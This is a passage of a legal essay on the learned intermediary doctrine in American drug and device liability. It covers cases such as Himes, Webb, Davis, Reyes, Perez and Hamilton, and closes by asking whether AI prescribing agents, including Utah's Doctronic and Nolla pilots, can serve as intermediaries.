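One reason is the **complexity of the subject**. Companies write their warnings for doctors, and patients might misunderstand even a simplified version. O'Hern allowed that this reason might still hold when a company advertises to the public. The California court also gives it weight, citing earlier courts' view that ordinary patients have "no way to evaluate" such technical material and might refuse treatment they need.

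Washington's courts put more emphasis on the doctor. In *Dearinger*, Owens's reasons are the doctor's independent judgment, the patient's reliance on it, the doctor's role in deciding what to tell the patient, and the difficulty of reaching patients directly. Owens largely presumes that doctors are independent because Washington law allows them to prescribe only for a legitimate medical purpose and subjects them to discipline if their negligence injures a patient.

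Those rules describe what doctors ought to do. O'Hern cites a 1997 survey of 1,000 patients by the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator, in which only a third said their doctors had told them about dangerous side effects of their drugs. The survey is old, and some of the patients may have forgotten what they heard, but it is still a reason to doubt that a warning given to a doctor usually reaches the patient.

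### What the doctor still owes the patient

The doctrine determines whom the maker must warn, but not what the patient is entitled to know. The doctor still has to obtain the patient's informed consent, and the maker's warning provides some of the information the doctor needs to do that.

Suppose a company learns that its arthritis drug causes kidney failure in one patient in 500. If the company warns the doctor but the doctor doesn't tell the patient, the patient may have a claim against the doctor but not against the company. If the company conceals the risk, the doctor can't warn the patient, and the patient may have a claim against the company. If both disclose the risk, the patient can decide whether the relief is worth it.

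Under this scheme, a patient can take a drug without knowing its risks even when the company and the doctor have both met their duties. About half of American jurisdictions judge a doctor's disclosure by medical custom. If doctors there do not customarily mention the kidney risk, the company can meet its duty by telling the doctor, and the doctor can meet theirs without mentioning it to the patient.

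A drug maker that fails to warn the doctor does not then have a duty to warn the patient instead. The plaintiff in *Himes* argued otherwise, but the California court disagreed. The maker still owes its duty to the doctor, so a patient who sues for a breach has to show that a proper warning to the doctor would have made a difference.

### *Himes* and the patient's power to refuse

The main issue in *Himes* was what counts as making a difference. Michelle Himes had severe depression, had tried at least nine drugs, and had been in hospital several times. Dr. Raymond Fidaleo recommended electroconvulsive therapy, in which a brief electric current through the head causes a seizure, and gave it to her 26 times. Himes says the only risk she heard about was short-term memory loss. She alleges that the treatment left her with permanent brain damage and severe amnesia, and that Somatics, which made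 the machine, never warned Fidaleo of either risk.

Somatics asked the trial judge to end the case early. It accepted, for the sake of argument, that the machine had caused her injuries and that its warnings were inadequate. But it pointed out that Fidaleo had testified he would have recommended the treatment even if he had known of the risk. The judge agreed that this defeated the claim.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, saw no evidence that a better warning would have changed Fidaleo's recommendation, but a jury might find that he would have passed the warning on. In 2022 the court therefore sent the California Supreme Court a certified question, a formal request to settle a point of state law. It asked whether Himes had to prove that a stronger warning would have changed her doctor's decision to prescribe, or whether she could instead prove that he would have passed the warning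 on and that a prudent person in her position would then have declined.

In June 2024, the California court unanimously chose the alternative. Under it, a judge or jury first considers what the doctor would have told the patient, including whether the doctor would still have recommended the treatment. They then decide whether an "objectively prudent person" in the patient's position would have refused the treatment despite that advice.

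Somatics had argued that the doctor's decision should settle the matter because patients rely on doctors to interpret technical warnings. Groban replied that this explains why the warning should go through the doctor, but not why the patient's choice should not count. If only the doctor's decision counted, there would be no need for informed consent. That seems right, because Himes would have to live with any amnesia, even though her doctor had the expertise to explain the risk.

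The court still gave the doctor's advice a good deal of weight. Himes would have heard about the dangers from a doctor who could put them in context, answer her fears and explain why he still favoured the treatment, rather than reading a bare list. Groban listed other relevant facts, including how severe the illness is, how well established the treatment is, and which alternatives exist or have already failed. He acknowledged that it may be rare for a prudent person to refuse a last resort that their doctor considers necessary to save their life.

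Himes wanted the court to ask what she herself would have done. Groban refused, because a patient who has already suffered the injury will find it easy to believe she would have said no. The objective test also works when the patient has died or cannot testify. But a patient who really would have refused, for unusual reasons, may lose under it.

The court reduced that problem by considering the patient's own circumstances. Groban cites a case about a largely paralysed man who depended on his arms and shoulders to move at all. Physical therapy had already given him about a 20 percent improvement. A jury could find that a prudent person in his position would have refused to have his shoulder manipulated under anaesthesia if he had known it could tear his rotator cuff and break a bone.

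Whether the doctor would have passed the warning on can by itself decide a patient's claim against the maker. The law firm Cooley (2024) notes that the Ninth Circuit revived Himes's claims because of evidence that Fidaleo, the doctor, would have done so. A patient whose doctor would have withheld the warning could not use this argument.

Somatics also claimed that Fidaleo had never read any of the material it sent him. The California court did not decide whether a doctor's failure to read warnings defeats a claim like this one. The question matters because a better warning cannot help a patient if the doctor would not have read it.

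After the Ninth Circuit sent *Michelle Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024) back to the trial court, the judge applied the new test and let the claim go forward in October 2024. Fidaleo had testified that he would have to see the warning himself, but that he would tell the patient about the risk and include it in his consent form. The judge also cited untried alternatives, such as individual therapy, and disputed evidence on the treatment's long-term safety and effectiveness.

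The Drug and Device Law Blog's *California district court punts on learned intermediary causation post Himes* (2024) objects that nobody had offered Himes individual therapy, and that nothing suggests she would have seen the disputed evidence. The objection about the evidence is fair, but the one about therapy is weaker, because the California court had listed available alternatives among the facts to weigh, and an alternative can be available even if no one has offered it.

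Other states may not follow California. Reed Smith's survey quotes a 2021 federal appeals decision, applying Florida law, that requires the patient to show that the doctor would not have used the product. Himes would probably have lost under Florida law. Groban found that only a few courts had expressly rejected her theory, most of them without explaining why, and that most state supreme courts had never considered it.

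### When the supplier has to justify its reliance

Drug makers do not have to show that they had good reason to expect a particular doctor to pass on a warning. Courts are less willing to assume that suppliers of other dangerous products had good reason to rely on someone else to pass one on. The leading California case on those suppliers is the state Supreme Court's *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), which concerned asbestos.

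In the 1970s, Special Electric brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the country's largest maker of asbestos products. Traces of it ended up in cement pipe. William Webb, a warehouseman and truck driver, handled the dusty pipe for about ten years. The pipe carried no warning, and no one told him the dust could cause cancer. In 2011 doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. A jury assigned 18 percent of the fault to Special Electric and 49 percent to Johns-Manville. The trial judge threw out the failure-to-warn verdict against Special Electric, but the higher courts disagreed.

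Special Electric argued that it did not need to warn a buyer that knew so much about asbestos. The court held that the buyer's expertise might not be enough. Under the sophisticated intermediary doctrine, a supplier must either warn the buyer or know that the buyer is, or should be, aware of the specific danger. The supplier must also actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to warn the people who will encounter the product.

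A supplier can reasonably rely on a buyer to warn users depending on how serious the danger is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and whether the supplier could warn users itself. If the product is extremely dangerous, the supplier may have to ask how the buyer warns users. The supplier should also consider whether the buyer knows the hazard, has a reputation for care, has its own legal duty to warn, or would lose sales by disclosing the danger. It may not ignore known signs that the buyer won't pass the warning on.

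The court contrasts Webb's case with one about ski bindings that did not work with certain untreated boots. The binding maker had warned the rental shop and taught it to recognise and treat the boots. The maker could not effectively reach individual skiers, and the shop had its own duty to protect them, so relying on the shop was reasonable. Special Electric, by contrast, offered no evidence that it had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. One of Special Electric's salespeople had told customers that crocidolite was safer than other asbestos. A former Johns-Manville employee testified that Johns-Manville had not warned its own workers before the mid-1970s.

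| | Learned intermediary | Sophisticated intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Who stands in between? | The prescribing doctor | A business that buys the product or material |
| What must the supplier tell them? | Any risk that is more than negligible and that doctors do not generally know | The specific danger, unless the supplier knows that the buyer is or should be aware of it |
| Must the supplier have good reason to expect them to pass it on? | Not ordinarily | Yes, and it must actually have relied on them to do so |
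| Who has to prove the point? | The patient must prove that the maker failed to warn the doctor | The supplier must prove that it met the conditions |

The difference makes sense for human intermediaries. A doctor owes duties to each patient and can lose a licence for neglecting them, whereas a pipe manufacturer may lose sales if it warns of cancer. But *Webb* requires evidence about the particular go-between, so it is the better model for one that no professional body vouches for, such as an AI agent.

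Two of the seven judges, Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye and Justice Chin, thought even *Webb* was too lenient. They agreed that Special Electric should lose, but the Chief Justice, writing for both, objected to letting a supplier stay silent because its buyer *should* know of a danger. Warning the buyer costs very little, she wrote, and Johns-Manville's long experience was mostly with a different and less deadly kind of asbestos. If each seller may assume that the next one already knows, everyone in the chain can stay silent and the user never gets a warning.

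## When the warning must reach the patient directly

The learned intermediary doctrine assumes that a doctor will consider whether a drug suits the particular patient. In a mass vaccination campaign, there may be no doctor present. With some contraceptives, a doctor signs the prescription, but the patient has largely made up her mind beforehand. A company that advertises on television reaches the patient before any doctor does. American courts have considered exceptions for all three situations, but they have accepted the one for mass vaccination much more readily than the other two.

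### A clinic without a doctor

In March 1963 Glynn Davis, a healthy thirty-nine-year-old, took a dose of polio vaccine at a public clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. Within thirty days he had symptoms of polio, and he was still paralysed from the waist down when his lawsuit against Wyeth, the vaccine's maker, reached the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The court's 1968 decision, *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.*, became the leading case on mass immunisation.

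Davis had swallowed Type III of Albert Sabin's oral vaccine, which contains live virus and very occasionally causes polio. In September 1962 the Surgeon General, the American government's chief public health officer, put the risk at less than one case per million doses. Most of the cases were adults, so he advised that mass campaigns give Type III only to children. A report that December said adults should take the vaccine only with full recognition of the very small risk, but it especially recommended vaccination for some, including those who, like Davis, had young children.

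The organisers in eastern Idaho, who also ran the West Yellowstone clinic, decided to include adults. The town had no doctor, so a pharmacist gave out the vaccine. John Franklin, a Wyeth salesman, had helped set up the clinics and ordered posters urging people to "KO Polio." Wyeth printed extracts from the Surgeon General's report in an insert, but it packed only one insert with each bottle of 100 doses, and neither the pharmacist nor Davis read it. Wyeth had also given the clinics an older fact sheet that described the vaccine as completely safe for all ages. Davis testified that the campaign had convinced him that taking part was his civic duty.

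Wyeth argued that a risk below one in a million was too small to mention. The court considered the size of the risk together with its severity and the good the vaccine might do, and asked whether it called for "a true choice judgment, medical or personal." The government had forecast that about 0.9 in every million people over twenty would catch paralytic polio in 1962, so Davis ran roughly the same risk with the vaccine as without it. The court added that people accept risks more readily to cure a disease they have than to prevent one they may never get. The court's test is close to the materiality test that *Canterbury* applied to doctors four years later.

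Wyeth also argued that it had warned the right people. Franklin had passed on the Surgeon General's warning to the local medical society, which bought the vaccine and chose to go ahead with the campaign. The court accepted that warning the doctor is enough for an ordinary prescription. But the clinics gave the vaccine to "all comers," and no doctor weighed the risk for any of them. The medical society had decided that the campaign was good for the public, but it had not decided whether Glynn Davis should take part.

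Wyeth therefore had to warn the people taking the vaccine or "make adequate provision" for someone else to warn them, for instance by requiring the medical society to do it. The court suggested posters, advertisements, spoken warnings, or a release for each person to read and sign. Wyeth had not arranged for anyone to warn them, and it knew from its own work on the campaign that the clinics were not doing so.

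Judge Hamlin dissented because Wyeth had told the medical society of the risk and had packed the insert with every bottle. The majority ordered a new trial, at which a jury would still have to decide whether the vaccine had caused Davis's polio.

### When the maker only ships the vaccine

Judge Wisdom's much-quoted defence of the learned intermediary doctrine comes from *Reyes*, a case that the drug maker, Wyeth, lost. A nurse at a county health clinic in Mission, Texas, gave Sabin vaccine to a young girl, who then developed polio. *Liability for the Production and Sale of Vaccines* (1985), a critical chapter in a National Research Council study of vaccine supply, explains that the case went further than *Davis* because Wyeth had no part in the Texas programme. The company had filled an order from the state health department and enclosed a warning in the package.

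Judge Wisdom held that this was not enough, because Wyeth knew that clinics customarily gave the vaccine to people who had received no individual medical advice. Wyeth had to warn them or make sure that the health department did. As the Supreme Court of Texas summarised the ruling in *Centocor, Inc. v. Patricia Hamilton and Thomas Hamilton* (2012), the family should have had either a complete warning they could understand or a doctor's judgment that the vaccine was "necessary and desirable for this patient," but they had neither.

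The National Research Council asks how Wyeth was supposed to warn people at distant clinics, and why it could not trust a state health department to do its job. The first question is fairly easy to answer, since Wyeth could have sent a form for parents with each shipment. The second is harder, because a health department has much better reasons to protect the public than a company that makes asbestos pipe. But Wyeth knew how such clinics usually worked, so it had some reason to check.

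The ruling on causation is easier to criticise. The court presumed that the girl's parents would have read a warning and acted on it, unless Wyeth showed otherwise. But polio was spreading in the area, so refusing the vaccine would have been dangerous. The court suggested that the child could first have had the older Salk vaccine, which contains killed virus. Two critics, Franklin and Mais, replied in 1977 that no American company made Salk vaccine between 1968 and 1975, and that doctors preferred Sabin's vaccine in an outbreak because they needed quick protection. Oklahoma's highest court declined to follow *Reyes* on this point, and required a man vaccinated during an epidemic to show that he would have refused the vaccine if warned.

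Paediatricians and public health officials had urged Wisdom not to hold Wyeth liable. He answered that people have a right "to choose and control what risk" they will take. This right is a good reason to tell parents about the danger even if nearly all of them will accept the vaccine, but a weaker reason to make a company pay for an injury that a warning would probably not have prevented.

The Fifth Circuit, the same federal appeals court, went further still in *Givens v. Lederle* (1977). A paediatrician had vaccinated a child in a private office, and the child's mother apparently caught polio from the child. The maker, Lederle, had told doctors that such cases were rare and that nobody could definitely attribute them to the vaccine. The paediatrician found this "very nebulous" and did not mention it to the mother. The court upheld a verdict against Lederle, partly because a jury could find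 that the warning to the doctor was inadequate. That reason was enough by itself, but the court also compared the paediatrician's office to the clinic in *Reyes*, although the child had a regular doctor who had decided that she needed the vaccine.

The Fifth Circuit later limited the exception. In a 1988 case, the child's own doctor had prescribed the vaccine and a nurse had given it under the doctor's supervision. The court held that the exception did not apply, because it covers only vaccinations without a doctor-patient relationship. That limit fits the reasoning in *Davis*, where the problem was that nobody had considered the individual, and it would not have mattered whether a nurse or a doctor gave the vaccine.

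### From lawsuits to standard statements

Vaccine makers took *Reyes* and *Givens* as a sign that they might have to pay for almost any injury. In 1976 the federal government planned to vaccinate nearly the whole population against swine flu, and the makers refused to supply the vaccine without legal protection. Congress responded by letting injured people sue the United States instead of the makers.

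More than 45 million people had the injection. The government's consent form mentioned the possibility of severe or even fatal reactions, but not Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The syndrome appeared in about one recipient in 100,000, or one in 200,000 by a later estimate. In 1978 Joseph Califano, the health secretary, announced that people who had developed it because of the vaccine could get compensation without proving negligence. He said this was because the form had not warned them of the syndrome and the government had urged them to have the injection.

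The National Research Council wonders how the form could have named a reaction nobody had reason to expect. That seems right as a point about fault. A general warning of severe reactions is about all anyone can honestly give when the specific danger is unknown, but the same wording conceals the danger once it is known.

Congress made a more lasting arrangement in the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. As enacted, the Act created a federal compensation programme and barred lawsuits based solely on a maker's failure to directly warn the injured person or their legal representative. It also required the government to produce standard statements of each covered vaccine's benefits and risks. Whoever gave the vaccine had to hand the statement to the patient or the child's parent beforehand.

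The Act thus removed the basis of the claim in *Reyes* for the vaccines it covered, but kept much of what Wisdom had wanted for parents. They could no longer sue the maker for not sending them a warning, but they would get a written one from the clinic. This resembles the "adequate provision" in *Davis*, except that the government wrote the warning and the maker did not have to arrange for its delivery. Every parent can learn from a standard statement that a reaction is possible, but someone at the clinic still has to find out whether a particular child has had one before.

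### When the patient has already chosen

The second exception covers patients who do see a doctor. In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1985), a woman alleged that birth control pills had caused her stroke. The highest court in Massachusetts held that the maker had to warn users of the pill directly. As O'Hern recounts the decision, the court thought the doctor often played only a passive part. A woman commonly decided for herself that she wanted the pill, so the prescription did not necessarily come from a doctor's skilled balancing of the risks. She might then see the doctor only once a year, with little chance to raise concerns in between.

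It was also hard for makers to argue that they could not reach these patients, because federal rules already required them to enclose a leaflet with the pill. Oklahoma's highest court relied on a similar fact in *Edwards v. Basel Pharmaceuticals* (1997), a case about nicotine patches, when it recognised an exception for products whose makers are required by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to warn patients directly. Once the regulator has decided that patients should have the information and has told the company to supply it, the company has no practical argument for warning only the doctor.

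Only a minority of states have adopted the exception for the pill. Arkansas's highest court applied the ordinary doctrine to the pill, and a federal trial court in Texas saw "no principled distinction" between contraceptives and other prescription drugs as long as a doctor is involved. That objection has some force, because people ask for other drugs by name too, and many get repeat prescriptions for years after one short conversation. The Massachusetts court described a real weakness in how doctors inform patients, but that weakness isn't limited to contraceptives. A court that applied its reasoning consistently would have to ask how much the doctor had contributed in each case, which would make the doctrine much less predictable.

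### Norplant and the magazine advertisements

The argument for an advertising exception comes from *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories*, a 1999 New Jersey decision. Wyeth's contraceptive Norplant consisted of six thin capsules that a doctor placed under the skin of a woman's upper arm, where they released a hormone for up to five years. Women who sued said Wyeth had begun a massive advertising campaign in 1991, on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* and *Cosmopolitan*. They said the advertisements praised Norplant's simplicity and convenience but mentioned no dangers.

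The women complained of many side effects, including headaches, depression, irregular bleeding and scars from having the capsules taken out. They cited one study in which a third of women had difficulty with the removal and 40 percent had pain. In another, 52 percent of doctors reported complications. Wyeth had won before trial, so none of this had been proved, and the higher court had to take the women's version as true.

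O'Hern argued that advertising to patients removes most of the reasons for warning only their doctors. A company that encourages women to ask for a product by name is treating them as the people who choose. It can hardly object that a warning would intrude on their relationship with the doctor, since its advertisement already has. It also cannot say that it has no way to reach them. By one estimate, drug companies spent $1.3 billion on advertising to consumers in 1998.

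If Wyeth had informed only doctors, the women could not have claimed that it should have warned them too, because the court did not require every drug maker to warn every patient. O'Hern distinguished leaving patients uninformed from misinforming them by promoting a product while withholding its side effects. This distinction is the most persuasive part of the decision. A woman who has read several times that Norplant is simple and convenient may come to the doctor with a less open mind than one who has heard nothing about it, and may not think to ask how it is removed.

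The court also gave makers a defence. If a company follows the FDA's rules on advertising, labelling and warnings, courts will presume that it has met its duty to consumers. A patient can rebut the presumption, but O'Hern wrote that compliance should be "virtually dispositive" unless the company deliberately concealed a danger or failed to disclose one it learned about later. The FDA's 1997 draft guidance for television and radio called for a statement of the major risks in the advertisement itself. It also called for several ways to get the full information, including a free telephone number, a website and advice to ask a doctor or pharmacist.

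A doctor had to implant Wyeth's capsules, but New Jersey's court ruled that this did not automatically end the maker's responsibility. It imagined a patient with diabetes who asks for a drug after seeing an advertisement that doesn't mention its special danger to diabetics. An overworked doctor prescribes it without asking about diabetes. In the court's view, both the doctor and the maker would still have a duty to warn, and a jury could divide the blame between them. Otherwise, a company could profit from advertising that pressures doctors to prescribe its drug, then avoid responsibility because the doctors should have resisted.

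To win back in the trial court, the women would still have to offer evidence that Wyeth's advertising broke FDA requirements and that the violation was a substantial factor in their injuries.

Two of the seven judges dissented. Justice Pollock, joined by Justice Garibaldi, thought the New Jersey legislature had already settled the matter. A 1987 statute measured a drug warning by what the prescribing doctor would ordinarily know, and the accompanying committee statement said "the warning is owed to the physician." The majority replied that the legislature had written this when companies sold drugs mainly to doctors. Pollock answered that the FDA had been publicly discussing advertising to consumers since at least 1985, and that the legislature knew this.

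Pollock also thought Norplant a poor product for the purpose. Patients cannot get it without a doctor, and a doctor about to cut into a patient's arm has every reason to discuss the risks with her. None of the five women chosen to test the legal question had seen an advertisement for it. He thought the majority had invented "a phantom record" to justify a new rule, and he objected that the parties never had a chance to argue about the presumption for companies that follow FDA rules.

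Pollock's dissent is more convincing on the facts, and the majority nearly conceded this when it admitted that Norplant was probably not the best context for the question. The majority wanted a rule that would also cover a heavily advertised diet drug with a hidden heart risk. Pollock's reading of the statute is also plausible. He said less about a patient who really was misled, beyond pointing out that the FDA already prohibits unbalanced advertising.

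### The Remicade video

Patricia Hamilton's case shows how the argument for direct warnings can fail. She had Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the digestive system, and had already lost part of her bowel to it. During a flare in December 2001, her specialist, Ronald Hauptman, saw only two options: steroids, which had given her severe side effects before, or an infusion drug called Remicade. They chose Remicade, and he referred her to a clinic run by another doctor, Michael Bullen.

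A nurse there started Hamilton's first infusion and then showed her a video that Centocor, the drug's maker, had supplied. A doctor in the video said that there were "very little side effects" and that adverse reactions were "extremely rare," though he also mentioned reports of life-threatening ones. The video told patients to talk to their own doctors. It did not mention lupus-like syndrome, a reaction that can cause joint pain, rashes and fatigue, although Centocor had described that risk in the package insert for doctors. Hamilton later said that Remicade had given her the syndrome, and a trial court awarded her and her husband about $4.6 million. An intermediate appeals court upheld most of the award by creating an advertising exception.

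The Supreme Court of Texas reversed the award in June 2012. The decision was unanimous, as Meece, Phillips and Shoebotham (2012) note in *Texas Supreme Court Rejects Direct-to-Consumer Exception to Learned-Intermediary Doctrine*, a law firm's bulletin. The court saw little resemblance between this case and the advertising in *Perez*. The Hamiltons had first heard of Remicade when a line of text on a television news channel reported its approval. Patricia had then agreed to the treatment with her doctor, and she saw the video only after the infusion had started. The doctors who prescribed the drug knew about lupus-like syndrome.

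That reasoning works well for the first infusion but less well for the later ones. Between April 2002 and September 2003, a different doctor, Adriana Pop-Moody, prescribed fourteen further infusions for Hamilton's joint pain. By then Hamilton had seen the video, and she could have declined each infusion. The court's better answer for this period was that Pop-Moody also knew of the risk, and that Hamilton chose to continue when Pop-Moody told her in April 2003 that she might have the syndrome.

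The risk also seems to have been very small. An internal Centocor email from April 2002 referred to 174 reports of the syndrome, which the Supreme Court of Texas compared with nearly 500,000 patients, a rate of about 0.03 percent. Reported cases usually undercount real ones, but the reaction would still have been rare at several times that rate. The Hamiltons had no evidence that adding these reports to the warning would have changed any doctor's decision.

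The ruling on Bullen is more troubling. He knew that Remicade could cause the syndrome, admitted that he had probably not warned Hamilton, and could not remember checking whether Hauptman had. Hauptman testified that he had explained the risks and benefits of both treatments. The court held that Bullen had to explain only the risks of the infusion process, because he had not prescribed the drug, and that handing over Centocor's video did not add to this duty. The court feared that a broader duty would make doctors second-guess one another and discourage companies from supplying educational material. But the ruling means that a doctor in Bullen's position may knowingly give a patient information that omits a risk of the drug, and rely on a colleague to have explained it.

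The Texas court left some forms of the advertising exception open. It expressly did not decide whether a company that gives patients intentionally misleading information would still have the doctrine's protection. It also said the law might sometimes hold a maker or a non-prescribing doctor liable for what they tell a patient. Hamilton lost largely because the video came too late to affect the original decision and because her doctors already knew what it left out.

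### West Virginia abandons the doctrine, then restores it

West Virginia's judges went much further than New Jersey's. On 19 May 1999 Nancy Gellner's family doctor prescribed Propulsid and gave her free samples that the maker, Janssen, had supplied. She died suddenly on the third day after she began taking it. Janssen said the drug was unsuitable for her because of her other illnesses and medicines, and that it had warned her doctor adequately. The doctor disputed that. Janssen asked the trial judge to exclude any argument that it should have warned Gellner herself, and when the judge refused, it took the question to the state's highest court.

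In *State of West Virginia ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl* (2007), three of the five justices on the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia refused to adopt the learned intermediary doctrine at all. Chief Justice Davis called its justifications "largely outdated and unpersuasive." Those justifications dated from a time when companies did not advertise prescription drugs to the public. Annual spending on such advertising had since risen from $12 million in 1989 to $2.38 billion in 2001, and patients were also looking for medical information on the internet.

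The majority saw no point in adopting a rule that needed so many exceptions. Courts in other states had made exceptions for vaccines, oral contraceptives, contraceptive devices, advertised drugs, drugs that companies had promoted too aggressively, and drugs withdrawn from the market. If makers could warn patients in all those situations, Davis reasoned, they could warn them in general. Makers also know the dangers and earn the profits, while patients bear the risk. If both the maker and the doctor failed to warn, a court could divide liability between them under the state's existing law.

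This goes further than the court's evidence supports. Its account of Gellner's case mentions no advertisement, and companies do not advertise every prescription drug. Being able to buy television time also doesn't mean a company can tell a particular patient which of her other medicines make a drug dangerous. Janssen blamed such a combination in this case, and a doctor with the patient's records is better placed to notice it. Still, a leaflet could have helped as a second safeguard, and the court was right that a duty to warn the patient need not excuse the doctor.

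The decision stood for nine years, until the West Virginia legislature restored the doctrine by statute in 2016. The statute required a patient suing over an inadequate warning to prove that the maker had unreasonably failed to warn the health-care providers who were in a position to reduce the risk.

### A minority rule

The advertising exception is a minority rule. When the Supreme Court of Texas surveyed the law in 2012, it found that only one other state high court, West Virginia's, had followed *Perez*, and it had done so by rejecting the whole doctrine. The 2016 statute then undid the West Virginia decision. The Texas court also listed five other jurisdictions that had refused the exception. All five refusals came from federal trial courts applying state law, so they show how those judges understood or predicted each state's law. The states' own high courts had not necessarily ruled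 on the question. The underlying doctrine, by contrast, has some support in every state.

The exception for mass immunisation has better support than the one for advertising. The American Law Institute included it in its commentary on the Restatement, under which makers should warn patients directly at mass immunisation clinics if a warning "is feasible and can be effective." For advertised drugs, and for drugs that must carry a patient leaflet, the institute gave the arguments on both sides and left the decision to the courts. Its caution is understandable, because a patient who has seen an advertisement may still have a doctor who knows the drug and has time to talk, whereas Glynn Davis had only a pharmacist who had not read the insert.

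## Judging whether an AI agent is fit to stand in between

The pharmacist who gave Glynn Davis his polio vaccine did not warn him of the risk or consider whether he should take it. Courts let drug makers warn doctors instead of patients because they expect doctors to do both. Their decisions about doctors, clinics and asbestos suggest five conditions for anyone in that position:

1. They have the risk information. The learned intermediary doctrine does not protect a maker that leaves doctors uninformed.
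2. They know the circumstances of the person who has to decide. Judge Wisdom's defence of the doctrine assumed a doctor who knew the patient as well as the drug.
3. They weigh the individual case, which nobody did for Davis.
4. Someone answers for their failures. Washington's highest court relied on the discipline that negligent doctors face.
5. They do pass the information on. Special Electric lost partly because it had no evidence that it had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone.

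None of these decisions sets out the whole list, and courts usually presume that a doctor satisfies most of it. An AI agent has no medical licence to support that presumption, so anyone who relies on an agent needs evidence that it satisfies each point.

### Behind the doctor or in the doctor's place

Whether the doctrine could protect an AI developer depends on whether a clinician stands between the software and the patient. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) distinguishes AI that supports a clinician from AI that advises patients directly. When software flags drug interactions in an electronic health record, for instance, the doctor still exercises judgment before any advice reaches the patient, so the doctrine may shield the developer from claims that it failed to warn. That reason for shielding the developer does not apply when a chatbot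 gives the advice itself. Etkin and Joralemon consider the developer's exposure to liability in such cases real and growing, although courts have not settled whether strict product liability, negligence or some other theory applies.

In an early ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal trial court in Florida held in May 2025 that a chatbot can count as a product in a design-defect claim, despite the disclaimers in its terms of service. The case settled in January 2026, before any appeals court reviewed the ruling. Because the ruling was about design, it did not decide what warnings a chatbot's developer must give.

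Even a doctor who is present may be unable to do what the doctrine assumes. Etkin and Joralemon cite Tschider (2025), who argues in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries* that clinicians cannot meaningfully mediate what they cannot inspect. Tschider warns that if courts rely on federal regulation and physicians' expertise anyway, more injured patients will go without compensation.

Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, illustrates the problem with an invented case. A cardiologist asks a language model how much apixaban, a blood thinner, to give an 82-year-old who weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.7, a sign of weak kidneys. The drug's label calls for half the usual dose if the patient meets at least two of three criteria: age 80 or older, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine 1.5 or higher. This patient meets all three. The model recommends the full dose and cites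 a guideline that does not exist. The busy doctor approves it, and the patient bleeds severely. Xu concludes that, contrary to the doctrine, the doctor is less able than the developer to detect this kind of failure.

The doctor in Xu's story could have caught the error by reading the label, without seeing inside the model. Opacity matters more when there is nothing to compare the answer with, as when software finds a pattern that no doctor can see in a scan.

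### Utah's prescribing pilots

Etkin and Joralemon mention a third arrangement, in which software takes the prescriber's place, but leave it aside. This has begun in Utah, under a state programme that temporarily waives some rules so that companies can test AI.

Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, including blood thinners, antidepressants and birth control pills. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) describes the process. Despite the title, the office and Doctronic signed the agreement in October 2025. The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network of pharmacy records, and then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies and other medicines. If the renewal fits clinical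 guidelines, it goes to the pharmacy; otherwise, a doctor takes over. The software is not allowed to start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

Nolla Health's pilot began in October 2026 and goes a step further, because its software issues first prescriptions. It covers acne treatments that adults apply to the skin. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can only choose among preapproved treatments, based on facial images and structured clinical data. Both companies plan to reduce physician review in stages:

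| Physician review | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Every prescription, before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients |
| A sample | 5–10% each month | A sample, weekly or monthly |

Accounts of the reviews in Nolla's last stage differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes weekly reviews of a sample. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, describes reviews of a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

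In April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making. State officials refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). Their response addressed the immediate worry but not what happens when a doctor no longer approves each renewal.

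### What the agent knows about the drug and the patient

An agent can easily have better access to risk information than a doctor. It can read a drug's entire label and reread it after every change. *A New Intermediary* (2025), a note by the law firm Winston & Strawn, suggests that drug makers may need to supply warnings in formats designed for AI. A company could then send every agent the current warning at almost no cost, instead of relying on someone to read the package insert.

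Access does not guarantee a correct answer. Etkin and Joralemon describe a 2024 study in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether patients could take the Covid drug Paxlovid with verapamil, a heart drug. ChatGPT reported no interaction, although the combination can cause dangerously low blood pressure. Nearly three quarters of its answers to drug questions were incomplete or wrong. Newer models have long since overtaken the one tested, so the figure does not indicate current error rates. The study still shows why an agent's fluency is poor evidence that it has the facts.

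Exam results are not much better evidence of fitness. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues that passing a medical board-style exam is no longer a meaningful benchmark, because a model can do well on test questions and still invent facts or behave unpredictably in practice. It would be more useful to ask the deployed agent about known drug interactions, check which label it consulted, and repeat the questions after each update. For Ruth's phone agent, the equivalent check is whether it opened the separate price schedule or only the summary page.

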